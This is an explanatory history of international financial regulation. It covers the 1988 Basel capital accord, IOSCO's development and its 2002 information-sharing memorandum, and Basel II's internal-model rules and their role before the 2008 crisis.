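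The Committee settled other disputes by simplifying the rules or leaving the choice to each country. European supervisors wanted a lower weight for home mortgages because losses on them had been small in most countries. The Committee agreed, although American supervisors at first proposed to keep the full weight in the United States, where house prices had fallen sharply in some regions. Several members wanted to leave out the risk that a change in interest rates would reduce the value of government bonds, so the Committee let each country choose a small weight or none for its own government's bonds.

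Foreign governments were even more delicate, since any list of safe and unsafe borrowers would offend the countries listed as unsafe. The December draft mostly gave foreign governments the full weight. In the final text, the Committee favoured members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and a few other countries that had special lending arrangements with the IMF. A loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, therefore needed no capital, while a dollar loan to the government of Singapore needed the full amount.

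The G10 governors approved the accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1990 to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% and until the end of 1992 to reach 8%. Lichtenstein notes that the American agencies had held back their final rules until more countries joined. The agencies completed the rules in 1989. She thought the framework left "no room for competitive laxity", which proved too optimistic.

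### The formula

The accord set the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at 8%, and core capital had to make up at least half of that minimum. The table applies the rule to a bank with $100 million in each of four kinds of assets. The bank's own government issued the bonds, and its country gives them a risk weight of zero.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital at 8% |
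|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $100 million | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Claims on banks | $100 million | 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | $100 million | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Company loans | $100 million | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $170 million | $13.6 million |

At least $6.8 million of the $13.6 million must be core capital. The bank's requirement equals only 3.4% of its unweighted assets. If it moved its $100 million of company loans into mortgages, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $120 million and its requirement to $9.6 million. But replacing loans to strong companies with loans to weak ones would not change the requirement, because all company loans have the same weight. Weak companies pay higher interest, so the rule gave banks an incentive to choose riskier borrowers within a class.

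The formula covered only the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In January 1996 the Committee added a requirement for losses from changes in market prices. It eventually replaced the accord with a more complex one, Basel II.

### Why the countries agreed

Political scientists disagree about why the members accepted a common rule. In a 1989 account of the negotiations, Ethan Kapstein emphasized that the debt crisis had frightened all the supervisors, that they had come to share an understanding of how to measure a bank's risks, and that the United States and Britain led them to a solution. The accord's design supports him, since several countries had chosen risk weights independently before 1987, and the British and American systems were similar enough to merge in three months. Shared beliefs do less to explain the timing. The members held much the same views in 1985 as in 1987, yet they reached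 no agreement until the United States and Britain made their own deal, which Kapstein's emphasis on leadership partly explains.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that politicians sometimes propose international rules to escape a dilemma at home, and intend foreigners to bear part of the cost. They reject the idea that the accord was a joint solution to a common problem. Congress faced voters who resented helping the banks and banks that resented higher capital requirements. Raising requirements for both American and foreign banks, especially the Japanese, would satisfy the voters and spare American banks some of the competitive damage. On this view, the bilateral deal worked because it removed the status quo as an option. Before January 1987, Japan could reject a common standard and keep its own rule without penalty, but afterwards it risked having its banks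 judged in New York and London by a measure that gave them no credit for the shares they held.

The 1983 law and the banks' comments of 1986 show that Americans wanted foreign banks to bear similar costs. There is much less evidence that the accord moved costs onto them. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way on whether it had levelled competition between banks, partly because accounting rules and the cost of raising capital also differ between countries. Britain does not fit the argument well either. The Bank of England had no equivalent of the 1983 law, and it had measured capital against risk for years before the Americans proposed to.

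Simmons (2001) argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that the size of the American and British financial centres was decisive. She assumes that the United States changes its rules for domestic reasons, whatever others do, and that other countries then decide whether to copy it. They have reason to copy its bank capital rules, because a bank from a country with looser rules looks less trustworthy to the banks it deals with. She cites accounts in which Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework because they feared their banks might not meet the standards prevailing in New York and London. In her view, once the dominant centres have changed their rules, negotiations settle only the details.

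The sequence of events fits Simmons's account, since the other countries agreed within a year of the bilateral deal. But the American agencies did not act as she assumes. They withdrew their 1986 proposal so they could negotiate with Britain, then postponed final rules until other countries came in, which suggests they thought acting alone would be too costly for their banks. The supposed innovation also drew a good deal on British practice. And the concessions over unrealized gains were important to Japan, whose largest banks would have had great difficulty meeting 8% without them.

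David Singer argued in 2004 that regulators face two competing demands. A regulator has to prevent bank failures, for which legislators will blame it, without imposing rules so costly that domestic banks lose business abroad and complain to the same legislators. Normally it can find a rule that satisfies both demands. After a crisis or a surge in foreign competition there may be no such rule, and the regulator then tries to get foreign regulators to tighten their rules too. This closely describes the Federal Reserve's position after 1983, and it explains why the agencies were reluctant to act alone, which Simmons's theory does not. It explains less well why regulators in Japan or Germany, who faced different pressures, agreed.

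Pressure at home therefore seems to best explain why the Americans wanted an international rule, and market power why the others stopped resisting one. Years of discussion in Basel had also given the negotiators a common approach to build on, and the Bank of England acknowledged that the bilateral scheme drew on the Committee's work. The result partly supports Verdier's prediction that disputes over standards end either with vague standards or with powerful states imposing their own. The United States and Britain forced the decision, and the broad second tier of capital gave the others enough latitude to accept it.

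### What happened to bank capital

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Committee ten years later. The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and it rose most in countries whose banks had started near or below 8%. The banks did not achieve this mainly by shrinking. The review covered twelve national banking systems over eight years, and capital grew in 88 of the 96 country-by-year cases. In 70 cases, both capital and risk-weighted assets grew.

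Japan was an exception in the early years. Its banks' average capital ratio fell in 1989, 1990 and 1991, by a total of three percentage points. Japan had fought to count unrealized stock gains as capital, and that concession made the accord acceptable to it. But the stock market began to collapse in 1990 and those gains disappeared with it, so the banks' capital shrank as the economy weakened.

It is hard to tell how much of the overall rise the accord caused. Investors and other banks might have demanded more capital anyway after the losses of the 1980s. A common ratio also helped them compare banks and avoid the weak ones, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of market pressure. Some national supervisors, including the British and American ones, also set higher ratios than the accord required. Because the accord covered all large international banks in the member countries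 at about the same time, researchers had no similar group of banks outside the accord to compare them with.

Some studies tried to get around this by comparing banks close to the minimum with banks well above it. If the rule mattered, the first group should have raised their ratios faster. Among 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995, those under pressure raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than the others. A study of 154 Swiss banks found a very small effect in the same direction. In the United States, undercapitalized banks raised their ratios by two to eight percentage points a year more than well-capitalized banks in the early 1990s. But a 1991 law also required American supervisors to act against banks whose capital fell too low, so that difference cannot all be attributed to the accord.

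An older American study shows the weakness of this method. Among 1,800 banks between 1983 and 1987, before the accord existed, those below the 7% requirement then in force raised their capital ratios by 1.4 percentage points a year more than the rest. That might reflect the national rule or the ordinary caution of bankers who were short of capital. Jackson and colleagues concluded that no study had proved that capital requirements make banks hold more capital than they otherwise would, although firmly applied standards did seem to make weak banks rebuild their capital sooner. Most of the research concerned American banks. Van Roy (2005), in *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios*, wrote that very little was still known about how banks elsewhere had reacted.

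The ratio also became a poorer guide to safety as banks learned to work around it. A bank with $50 million of loans to very sound companies needed $4 million of capital, which was often more than it thought the loans justified. Through securitization, the bank could sell the loans to a separate company that paid for them by issuing bonds. The loans then no longer counted in the bank's ratio, even if the bank had promised to absorb some of the losses on them. The bank kept its riskier loans, which needed no more capital per dollar. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had about $200 billion of securitized assets other than mortgages outstanding, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks had other reasons to securitize, such as raising money cheaply, but the practice was making the reported ratios of some of the largest banks less meaningful.

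Higher capital requirements may also have reduced lending. A bank that cannot raise new capital can restore its ratio by lending less, and there is some evidence that American property companies and small firms found it harder to borrow in the early 1990s for this reason. Demand for loans was also weak during the recession, so it is hard to isolate the rule's effect here too.

### Adoption outside the Committee

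The Committee wrote the accord for large international banks in its twelve member countries, but supervisors elsewhere were paying attention before it existed. In his report for 1986, the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking listed the new US–UK agreement among the factors that would affect supervision there. By 1999 about 100 countries had implemented the accord, according to Jackson and colleagues.

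Simmons reports a mid-1990s survey that found capital requirements of some kind in all 129 participating countries. In 92% of cases, supervisors said they used risk weights like those of the accord. These figures are self-reported, and a country could adopt the formula while letting its banks overstate the value of their loans. Simmons allows that the figures may be exaggerated but takes them as evidence that countries at least wanted to appear to follow the standard.

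She attributes this mainly to market pressure. Bernie Fraser, the head of Australia's central bank, said in 1995 that once the G10 had adopted the rule, banks from countries that did not follow risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". A bank with that reputation pays more to borrow from other banks, or cannot borrow from them at all. The argument is persuasive for countries whose banks borrowed abroad, but less so for countries whose banks did little international business. Some governments also did not have a free choice, because in 1989 the European Community made similar ratios legally binding on its members, several of which had no seat in Basel.

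The IMF also promoted the standard after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Every economic programme it discussed with the Asian countries that sought its help referred to the Basel standards. Indonesia promised to bring its banks' capital ratios to 4% by the end of 1998, 8% a year later and 10% by the end of 2000, at a cost then estimated at nearly 15% of its annual output. Simmons considers IMF pressure much less important than market pressure. In Indonesia's case the two are hard to separate, because the government needed IMF loans when private lenders had lost confidence in its banks.

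## IOSCO: from a regional association to the world's securities standard setter

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the Basel Committee's counterpart for share and bond markets. Unlike the Committee, it admitted regulators from nearly every country with a stock market, and its attempt to agree on a capital rule failed in 1992. It had more success with a 2002 agreement under which members collect evidence for each other's fraud investigations.

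### From Quito to Madrid

Sommer, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes in *IOSCO* (1996) that securities regulators from North and South America formed an association in 1974, largely under American leadership. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?* traces the association to contacts between the SEC and Latin American officials who were trying to create their own securities commissions.

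In April 1983 eleven of these agencies met in Quito, Ecuador, and decided to open the association to the rest of the world. Regulators from France, Indonesia, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined the following year. According to *International organizations*, a summary by the Polish financial regulator KNF, the 1986 annual conference in Paris was the first outside the Americas, and members agreed there to create a permanent secretariat. The secretariat opened in Montreal, where a Quebec law incorporated IOSCO as a non-profit body, and moved to Madrid in 2001.

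Between 1989 and 1995 the number of regular members, nearly all of them national regulators, rose from 45 to 73. China and Russia joined in 1995. IOSCO's annual revenue grew from $115,000 to $991,000, most of it from dues of $5,000 per member. In August 2018 IOSCO had 219 members, of which 128 were national regulators with a vote (IOSCO, 2019). The others included stock exchanges, industry bodies and provincial regulators. Together the members regulated more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in over 115 jurisdictions.

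Each national regulator has one vote in the Presidents Committee, which meets once a year. For a long time, a smaller Technical Committee did most of the policy work for developed markets. Richard Breeden, the SEC's chairman, proposed reorganizing this committee in 1990 and then became its chairman too. In 1996 it consisted of sixteen agencies from the larger markets, and it chose its own members. IOSCO was therefore an open association that contained a small group similar to the Basel Committee. After 2010 the members merged the Technical Committee into a new board. According to Egli Costi (2015), in *Institutional Evolution and Characteristics of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*, the board has 34 seats, about half of them held by regulators of the largest markets.

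### Evidence held abroad

Egli Costi contrasts IOSCO, which had no founding crisis, with the Basel Committee, which was created in response to bank failures. Regulators joined IOSCO because more of the trading they supervised was crossing borders, and many also wanted American expertise. Irving Pollack, another former SEC commissioner, thought they joined because the SEC's system was probably the best in the world. He was not a neutral judge, but many early members were building their commissions from scratch.

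The SEC needed evidence from abroad. In 1981 it investigated people who had bought shares and options in an American mining company, St. Joe Minerals, through a Swiss bank the day before a takeover bid. The bank cited Swiss secrecy law and disclosed its customers' names only after a New York judge threatened to fine it $50,000 a day. A court could do this only to a bank with an office in New York. Such threats also angered foreign governments, which saw them as applying American law in their territory.

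The SEC instead signed memoranda of understanding with foreign regulators, one country at a time. In a typical memorandum, each side states that it intends to share information the other needs, but neither is legally bound to. Simmons found that US regulators had more than 90 memoranda and similar agreements by the end of 1997, compared with 45 for British regulators and four for Japanese ones. Of the 49 countries with any such agreement, 21 had signed their first with the United States. Confidentiality was a frequent worry. In 1989 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that some foreign officials feared the American freedom of information law would make public what they had shared in confidence.

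IOSCO encouraged the practice. In 1991 its Technical Committee published ten principles for writing a memorandum, and within five years regulators around the world had signed more than 200 memoranda. In 1994 the members complained of "under-regulated and uncooperative" jurisdictions, and each agreed to write an assessment of how far it could help foreign regulators. Other members could read these assessments, but nobody verified them.

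Simmons judged in 2001 that IOSCO was passive and its membership too broad for it to be more than symbolic. She saw no reason for it to be anything else, because a securities fraud usually harms investors in a few countries, whereas a bank failure can spread through the whole financial system. She thought the regulators of a large market therefore needed agreements with only a few foreign counterparts. She made an exception for sharing information about large firms' trading positions. The British bank Barings had collapsed in 1995 after building up positions on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and neither exchange could see the total.

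### The failed talks on capital

Securities firms need capital because they hold shares and bonds whose prices can fall. When regulators calculate how much capital a firm has, they usually deduct a percentage, known as a haircut, from the value of these holdings. If the haircut is 15%, a firm with $100 million of shares must in effect have $15 million of its own money behind them.

By the early 1990s banks and securities firms were increasingly in the same business, and regulators worried that trading would move to whichever type of firm or country had the lower capital requirement. IOSCO's Technical Committee sent the Basel Committee a proposal for common minimums. A New York lawyer quoted in American Banker's *Global meeting soon on securities ratios* saw "a tremendous advantage" in being first with a detailed plan.

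The two committees first met jointly on 28 and 29 January 1992. In *Joint Statement*, Breeden and Corrigan (1992) announced preliminary agreement on the building block approach. It divides the risk of a share portfolio into general risk, the chance that the whole market falls, and specific risk, the chance that one company's shares do badly. Shares that a firm has sold short (borrowed and sold, so that it gains if they fall) can offset general risk but not specific risk.

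Sommer gives the percentages as 8% for general risk and 4% to 8% for specific risk, depending on how diversified and easily sold the shares are. A firm that owned $100 million of shares and had sold none short would need $12 million to $16 million of capital. If it had also sold $80 million of other shares short, it would need $1.6 million for general risk (8% of its $20 million net position) and, at the lowest rate, $7.2 million for specific risk (4% of its $180 million gross position), or $8.8 million in total. The SEC's minimum haircut of 15% would have required at least $15 million for the shares it owned, before counting the short sales.

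Under the January understanding, regulators with a stricter method could keep it if they showed that it required at least as much capital as the building blocks. The committees expected to publish proposals that summer. But when IOSCO met in London in October, Breeden called the plan "imprudent in the extreme". Vaughan reported in *Brittan defies US on securities rules* that Britain's securities regulator supported the plan and that the European Community had already built it into its Capital Adequacy Directive, a law covering both banks and securities firms. Sir Leon Brittan, the Commission's vice-president, told the conference that no national regulator could expect to impose its system on everyone else. An emergency committee meeting ended without agreement.

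Breeden feared that the plan would weaken protection against the insolvency of securities firms. Yet as Sommer points out, the United States would not have had to adopt it even if IOSCO had approved it. Competition is one plausible explanation for the refusal. American firms would have faced foreign rivals that held less capital but still met an international standard, and they could have cited that standard to press the SEC for a lower requirement.

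The Federal Reserve had been in a similar position in the 1980s, but Congress had told it to press for higher capital abroad, while the SEC had no such instruction and was satisfied with the strict rule it already had. The SEC also lacked the British support that the Federal Reserve had in 1987. In 1992 Britain sided with the rest of Europe, which could go ahead with its own directive. Europe did not copy the SEC's haircuts, which fits poorly with Simmons's theory that other countries follow the dominant financial centre, although this case was not one of the four she studied.

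The SEC organized a separate council of regulators from the Americas in 1992, and Sommer suspects this quarrel was one of the reasons. The dispute was still unresolved in 1996. Much later, IOSCO's *A Comparison and Analysis of Prudential Standards in the Securities Sector* compared countries' capital rules without proposing a common one.

### The 1998 Principles and standards written by others

IOSCO's members found it easier to agree on general aims. In 1998 they adopted the *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation*, which set three goals: to protect investors, to keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and to reduce systemic risk. The document contained 30 principles based on these goals, and a 2010 revision raised the number to 38. Under one principle, the public regulator should oversee stock exchanges and other industry bodies that supervise their own members, and these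 bodies should observe standards of fairness and confidentiality.

A principle like this lets each country decide how much oversight is enough, so a country with a large market could usually agree to it without changing much. The same latitude made compliance hard to judge. In 2003 IOSCO published a detailed method for assessing whether a country meets the principles. The IMF and World Bank use this method in their reviews of national financial systems. Since 2012 a committee of 27 regulators has also encouraged IOSCO's members to implement the principles.

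IOSCO relied on a private body, the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), to set standards for company accounts. Accountancy bodies had founded the IASC in 1973, and it was writing rules that companies could use everywhere. National rules could produce very different results from the same business. Simmons cites Daimler-Benz, which made a profit of 615 million marks in 1993 under German rules but a loss of 1.8 billion marks when it restated its accounts under American rules to list its shares in New York.

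IOSCO supported this work but would not approve the standards until the IASC had completed a full core set. In 1994 the IASC's chairman, Eiichi Shiratori, told IOSCO's annual meeting that this was unfair. He argued that the SEC accepted American accounting standards one at a time, even though the American standard setter had not finished its work on financial instruments. The two organizations settled the dispute in July 1995, largely at the SEC's initiative. They agreed that the IASC would complete the core standards by 1999, and IOSCO could then endorse them for companies raising money across borders.

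IOSCO endorsed thirty of the international accounting standards in May 2000 but let members keep asking foreign companies to reconcile their accounts with national rules. The SEC required this until 2007. Simmons argued that the SEC also influenced the content of the standards, because so many companies wanted access to American investors that international rules had little credibility unless the SEC accepted them. The standards it had accepted by the time Simmons wrote were close to American practice.

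In July 2023 IOSCO endorsed two standards from the International Sustainability Standards Board on what companies should disclose about climate and other sustainability risks. Specialists outside government had again done the drafting, and IOSCO added the approval of the officials who decide what listed companies must publish. Its members remain free to ignore either endorsement.

### The 2002 memorandum

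After the attacks of September 2001, IOSCO looked for a faster way to share information than hundreds of separate agreements. In May 2002 it adopted a multilateral memorandum of understanding, a single text for all members to sign. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator can sign only if its national law lets it do what the text describes.

A signatory must be able to obtain and hand over records of trades in securities and derivatives, including bank and broker records, and information about who really owns an account or company. Bank secrecy must not prevent this, nor must blocking laws, which forbid people to give information to foreign authorities. An applicant answers a questionnaire about its powers, and a screening group of officials from other members checks the answers against the applicant's legislation. Applicants that pass are listed in Appendix A. A member whose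 law falls short can commit to seeking the necessary changes and be listed in Appendix B. DerivSource reported that South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to Appendix A after closing the gaps in their powers.

In 2005 IOSCO set 2010 as its target for rapidly expanding the number of signatories. In 2010 it asked the remaining members to sign by 1 January 2013. It promised technical help to members that had difficulty and later added penalties for those that missed the deadline.

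| Date | Consequence for members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2013 | IOSCO names them on its website |
| 30 September 2013 | They cannot nominate candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO asks those in leadership posts to step down |
| 30 June 2014 | They lose their places on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | They lose their votes |

The September 2013 resolution also suggested that regulators take precautions with firms and individuals from places that had not signed. Investment Executive noted that Hong Kong already had such a requirement for overseas companies seeking a stock exchange listing. A country that stayed outside risked its companies' access to foreign markets, as with the Basel Committee's standards after BCCI. IOSCO now also requires regulators to sign before they can become ordinary members.

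The memorandum had 86 signatories in May 2012. By September 2013, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed, according to Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation*. Global Custodian reported that 23 of the other 28 had formally committed to change their laws. The hundredth member signed in 2014, and by 2019 LexBlog counted 123 signatories, including two American regulators. Most members had therefore signed before the harsher penalties took effect, and those that had not were mainly waiting for legislation.

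A regulator could lose its vote because its parliament had not changed bank secrecy law, which the regulator could not change itself. But the threat also gave it an argument to use at home, much as the Swedish delegate Danielsson had wanted a report from Basel to convince his colleagues. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU ten years of enhancing cross border enforcement cooperation* describes the 2012 measures as a way to help regulators who struggled to get support from their governments or legislatures.

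Verdier had argued in 2009 that networks like IOSCO could neither monitor nor punish their members. IOSCO found a way to do some of both, but on a matter that was relatively easy to check. Officials can tell whether a country's law allows its regulator to obtain bank records by reading the law. It is harder to check whether the regulator answers a particular request promptly and fully, and the published penalties did not cover failures to do so.

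Regulators made 520 requests for information under the memorandum in 2006, 1,624 in 2010 and 2,374 in 2012, according to DerivSource. Most concerned insider trading, market manipulation or false statements to investors. In one Australian case, six foreign regulators helped trace the offshore trades of a former Macquarie Bank fund manager, who had made about A$1.4 million. Australia's regulator obtained a criminal conviction in less than seven months. Dutch and Swiss authorities helped the SEC recover $230 million in a fraud case against an American investment adviser.

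In March 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version with wider powers. Signatories can share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and can compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, by Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC. Regulators have been slower to sign this version. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain brought the number of signatories to thirty when they signed in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025).

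### Effects on national law and enforcement

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) tested whether IOSCO changed what regulators do at home, which counts of signatures and requests do not establish. They studied insider trading, which means trading shares on important information that the public does not have. Using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006, they examined separately whether a country adopted rules against insider trading and whether it went on to enforce them. The distinction matters because a government can pass a ban to please foreign investors and never prosecute anyone.

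Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt the rules, and IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules once they had adopted them. These findings bear on whether rules spread through persuasion or through the power of a dominant regulator, which Slaughter's examples could not settle. Adoption seems to have depended more on a relationship with a regulator like the SEC, and enforcement more on belonging to a wider group that exchanged experience. But the SEC also trained many foreign regulators, so a direct tie could have worked through either power or persuasion.

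The countries also chose whether to join. A government that already intended to prosecute insider trading had more reason to send its regulator to IOSCO, and might have enforced its law without help from other members. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, later examined how domestic politics influences the decision to join such networks. If it does, members and non-members probably differed before membership could have any effect.

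Silvers looked at the 2002 memorandum more directly, in a summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018). He measured how likely the SEC was to take action against US-listed foreign companies for offences such as misreporting or insider trading. That likelihood rose sharply when a company's home country joined the memorandum. The increase appeared only in the countries that joined and only when they joined, so a general trend towards tougher enforcement is an unlikely explanation. Bilateral agreements had no discernible effect.

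This result counts against Simmons's view that a few bilateral agreements gave the large markets what they needed. The screening may explain the difference, because many countries had to remove legal obstacles before they could sign, whereas regulators signing a bilateral memorandum usually promised only what existing law allowed. If so, much of the effect came from changes in national law that IOSCO made a condition of signing.

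## Basel II and the 2008 crisis

While IOSCO was screening its members' laws, the Basel Committee was replacing its capital accord. It proposed the new version in June 1999 and issued the final text, known as Basel II, in June 2004. Basel II let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and in trials this sharply reduced the capital most of them had to hold. The financial crisis began in 2007, the year European banks started to apply the new rules. The Committee had thirty years of experience by then, so its critics looked for faults in how it made rules and who took part.

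### Why the Committee replaced the 1988 accord

Banks had learned to work around the 1988 accord by securitizing safe loans and keeping risky ones. The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2009) writes in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* that capital in the banking system was declining again by the end of the 1990s. The Committee announced a review in September 1998. In its first proposal, it promised to keep the overall level of capital at least as high, to keep competition between banks fair, and to cover more kinds of risk.

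The new accord had three parts, which the Committee called pillars. The first kept the 8% minimum but changed the risk weights and added a capital requirement for operational risk, the risk of losses from, for example, fraud or failed computer systems. The second required supervisors to review each bank's own assessment of its risks and let them demand more capital. The third required banks to publish enough information for investors to judge the banks' risks.

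### Risk weights from banks' own models

Basel II offered banks a choice of methods for calculating risk weights. Under the standardized approach, many weights depended on grades from commercial credit rating agencies. Under the advanced internal ratings-based approach, a bank itself estimated how likely each group of borrowers was to default within a year, how much they would owe at that point, and what share of that amount the bank would lose. The bank then put these estimates into the supervisors' formula to get the risk weight.

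Suppose a bank has $100 million of mortgages. It expects 0.5% of the borrowers to default in a year, and it expects to lose 16% of what they owe after it sells their houses. Its expected loss is $100 million × 0.5% × 16%, or $80,000, which it covers from reserves. The formula estimates how much larger the loss could be in a very bad year, and the bank holds capital against the difference. Estimates like these led to a risk weight of roughly 15% in an American trial of the rules.

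Under the 1988 accord, the same $100 million of mortgages had a weight of 50% and needed $4 million of capital. At a 15% weight, risk-weighted assets fall to $15 million and the capital requirement to $1.2 million. The bank can pay the other $2.8 million to its shareholders or use it to support another $233 million of similar mortgages.

Supervisors had a serious reason to consider models, because a bank could use its own records to distinguish strong companies from weak ones, which the old weights did not do. The Committee had also set a precedent with its 1996 amendment, which let banks use models for losses from changes in market prices. But these models had already performed badly when Russia's government bonds collapsed in 1998. On five days in one quarter, Bankers Trust's losses exceeded a level that its model predicted they would exceed on only one day in a hundred.

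At first, many supervisors doubted that models of loan losses were good enough. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" in September 1998, and two Federal Reserve economists found the rating systems of large American banks less advanced than people assumed. The June 1999 proposal gave the idea only a few paragraphs, but the next draft, in January 2001, contained a full method.

### The American trial

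The American agencies tested the finished rules before adopting them. In October 2004 they began their fourth quantitative impact study, or QIS-4, in which banks calculated their capital requirements under both the old and the new rules. Twenty-six institutions with more than 57% of US banking assets took part. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) describes QIS-4 as a best-efforts exercise in which the agencies set no minimum standard for taking part and did not check the submissions.

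Total required capital fell by 15.5%, and half the institutions reported a fall of 26% or more. Requirements fell by 61% for ordinary mortgages and 74% for home equity loans, but rose by 66% for credit cards. *Basel II and the Potential Effect on Insured Institutions* (2005), published by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, reported that changes at individual institutions ranged from a fall of 47% to a rise of 55%. Every bank's requirement for mortgages fell, by between 18% and 99%.

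To check whether some banks had safer customers, the agencies asked several banks to assess the same large company loans, which the banks had made jointly, and mortgages with identical features, such as a given credit score and a loan worth 80% of the house. The banks still arrived at materially different capital requirements, and some banks' requirements were consistently lower than others'. The agencies concluded that the requirements varied more because of the banks' data and methods than because of differences in their loans.

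The size of the overall fall is harder to interpret. The economy was strong in 2004, and the agencies thought requirements for some kinds of loan could swing by 20% or more between good and bad years. Few banks had allowed for a downturn when estimating their losses, which made the requirements too low. Some banks had missing data and chose cautious figures, or could not take credit for collateral, which made their requirements too high. The trial also left out a 6% upward adjustment that the Committee had included in its 2004 text. The agencies could not say whether a working system would require more or less capital than the trial suggested.

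In September 2005, American regulators postponed Basel II and planned to limit how far a bank's capital requirement could fall during a three-year transition. They also kept the leverage ratio, an older American rule that compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them for risk. The FDIC calculated that the leverage ratio would become the effective minimum for most of the banks in the Basel II trial, because their requirements under Basel II were so low.

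The Committee was less cautious. A later international trial, QIS-5, found that capital requirements would fall by between 7.1% and 26.7% for groups of banks using the advanced approach, and rise by 1.7% for those using the standardized one. The trade publication Risk reported in *QIS5 results show US right to worry* that one American regulator felt vindicated, while Committee members said they would make no adjustments. On these figures, Basel II would miss at least two of its original aims, because it would reduce the largest banks' capital and give them an advantage over smaller ones.

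### Northern Rock and Bear Stearns

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, reported a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007. It began using the advanced approach that June, and its risk-weighted assets almost halved. In July it raised its dividend. Its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, later said that completing the Basel II process had left the bank with "surplus capital" to return to shareholders. On 14 September its depositors began the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. According to Lall, Northern Rock was complying with Basel II when it collapsed, but its capital was only 2% of its total assets.

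The reported ratio had flaws even before the change of method. Property Week, citing The Times, reported that the bank had breached capital rules six months before its collapse without telling shareholders. British supervisors set each bank an individual requirement above the international minimum of 8%, so a bank could breach its own requirement and still publish a ratio above the minimum. Other British banks were also weaker than their ratios suggested. Their capital fell from 4.7% of unweighted assets in 2000 to 3.2% in 2006, according to a chapter in *The Future of Financial Regulation*.

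Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, had an estimated capital ratio of 13.5% at the end of February 2008. It calculated the ratio by the Basel method under a voluntary SEC programme, which expected at least 10%. On 10 March it had $18.1 billion of cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. Three days later it had $2 billion, and on 16 March it agreed to a takeover by JP Morgan Chase. These figures come from the SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008). In the letter, Christopher Cox attributed the bank's fate to a lack of confidence rather than a lack of capital.

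Cox was defending his own agency's supervision, but a shortage of cash did bring down both firms. Northern Rock relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, which closed to it in August 2007. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed its directors for a "reckless business model" and its supervisor for not restraining them. Basel II set no minimum for liquidity, so a bank could satisfy it and still run out of money within days. More capital might have made lenders less nervous, though neither case can prove it.

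### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Lall argues that large international banks captured the Committee while it was writing Basel II. They worked mainly through the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington-based association of large banks. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Committee, had helped found it. William McDonough, who presided over most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and knew the IIF's director well.

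The Committee held closed meetings and had frequent private conversations with the industry. The IIF had lobbied for internal models since November 1997, and its working groups helped draft parts of the accord. By 2001 it could list seven areas in which the Committee had taken its advice. Other trade associations, including the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), worked on more specialized subjects. Lall attributes four changes to this lobbying.

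| Subject | Committee's early proposal | Main lobby | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Weights based on agencies' ratings | IIF | Large banks may use their own ratings |
| Market prices | A standard method for all banks (1993) | IIF | Banks may use their own models (1996) |
| Credit derivatives | An additional capital charge | ISDA | The Committee drops the charge (2001) |
| Securitized loans with the top rating | 20% weight | American and European securitization forums | As little as 7% under the advanced approach |

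The last change reduced the capital that banks had to hold against $100 million of top-rated securities from $1.6 million to $560,000. Banks later suffered some of their worst losses on such securities. A former Committee member told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book" (the assets that banks hold to trade).

Lall considers timing the most important factor. Large banks heard about the Committee's plans first and influenced them while they could still be changed. Associations of small American banks joined in only after the 2001 draft, by which time the Committee had spent years on internal models and was unwilling to start again. No parliament had to ratify the accord, so latecomers had no second chance to block it. The Committee's informality had helped it act quickly, but it also favoured those who already knew its members.

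This is good evidence that banks had access and often got what they asked for, but weaker evidence that lobbying was the cause, because supervisors had their own reasons for wanting rules that followed risk more closely. Lall also selected subjects on which the banks had won, and they did not win everywhere. The trial showed much higher capital requirements for credit cards, and operational risk, which had no separate charge under the old rules, accounted for about a tenth of the new total.

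Kevin Young examined lobbying more broadly in his doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010). He studied campaigns by private groups at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, combining detailed histories with statistical comparison. He found that private groups had influence in several important cases, but that it required a fragile combination of conditions, none of which was enough on its own. A campaign's success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed with each other.

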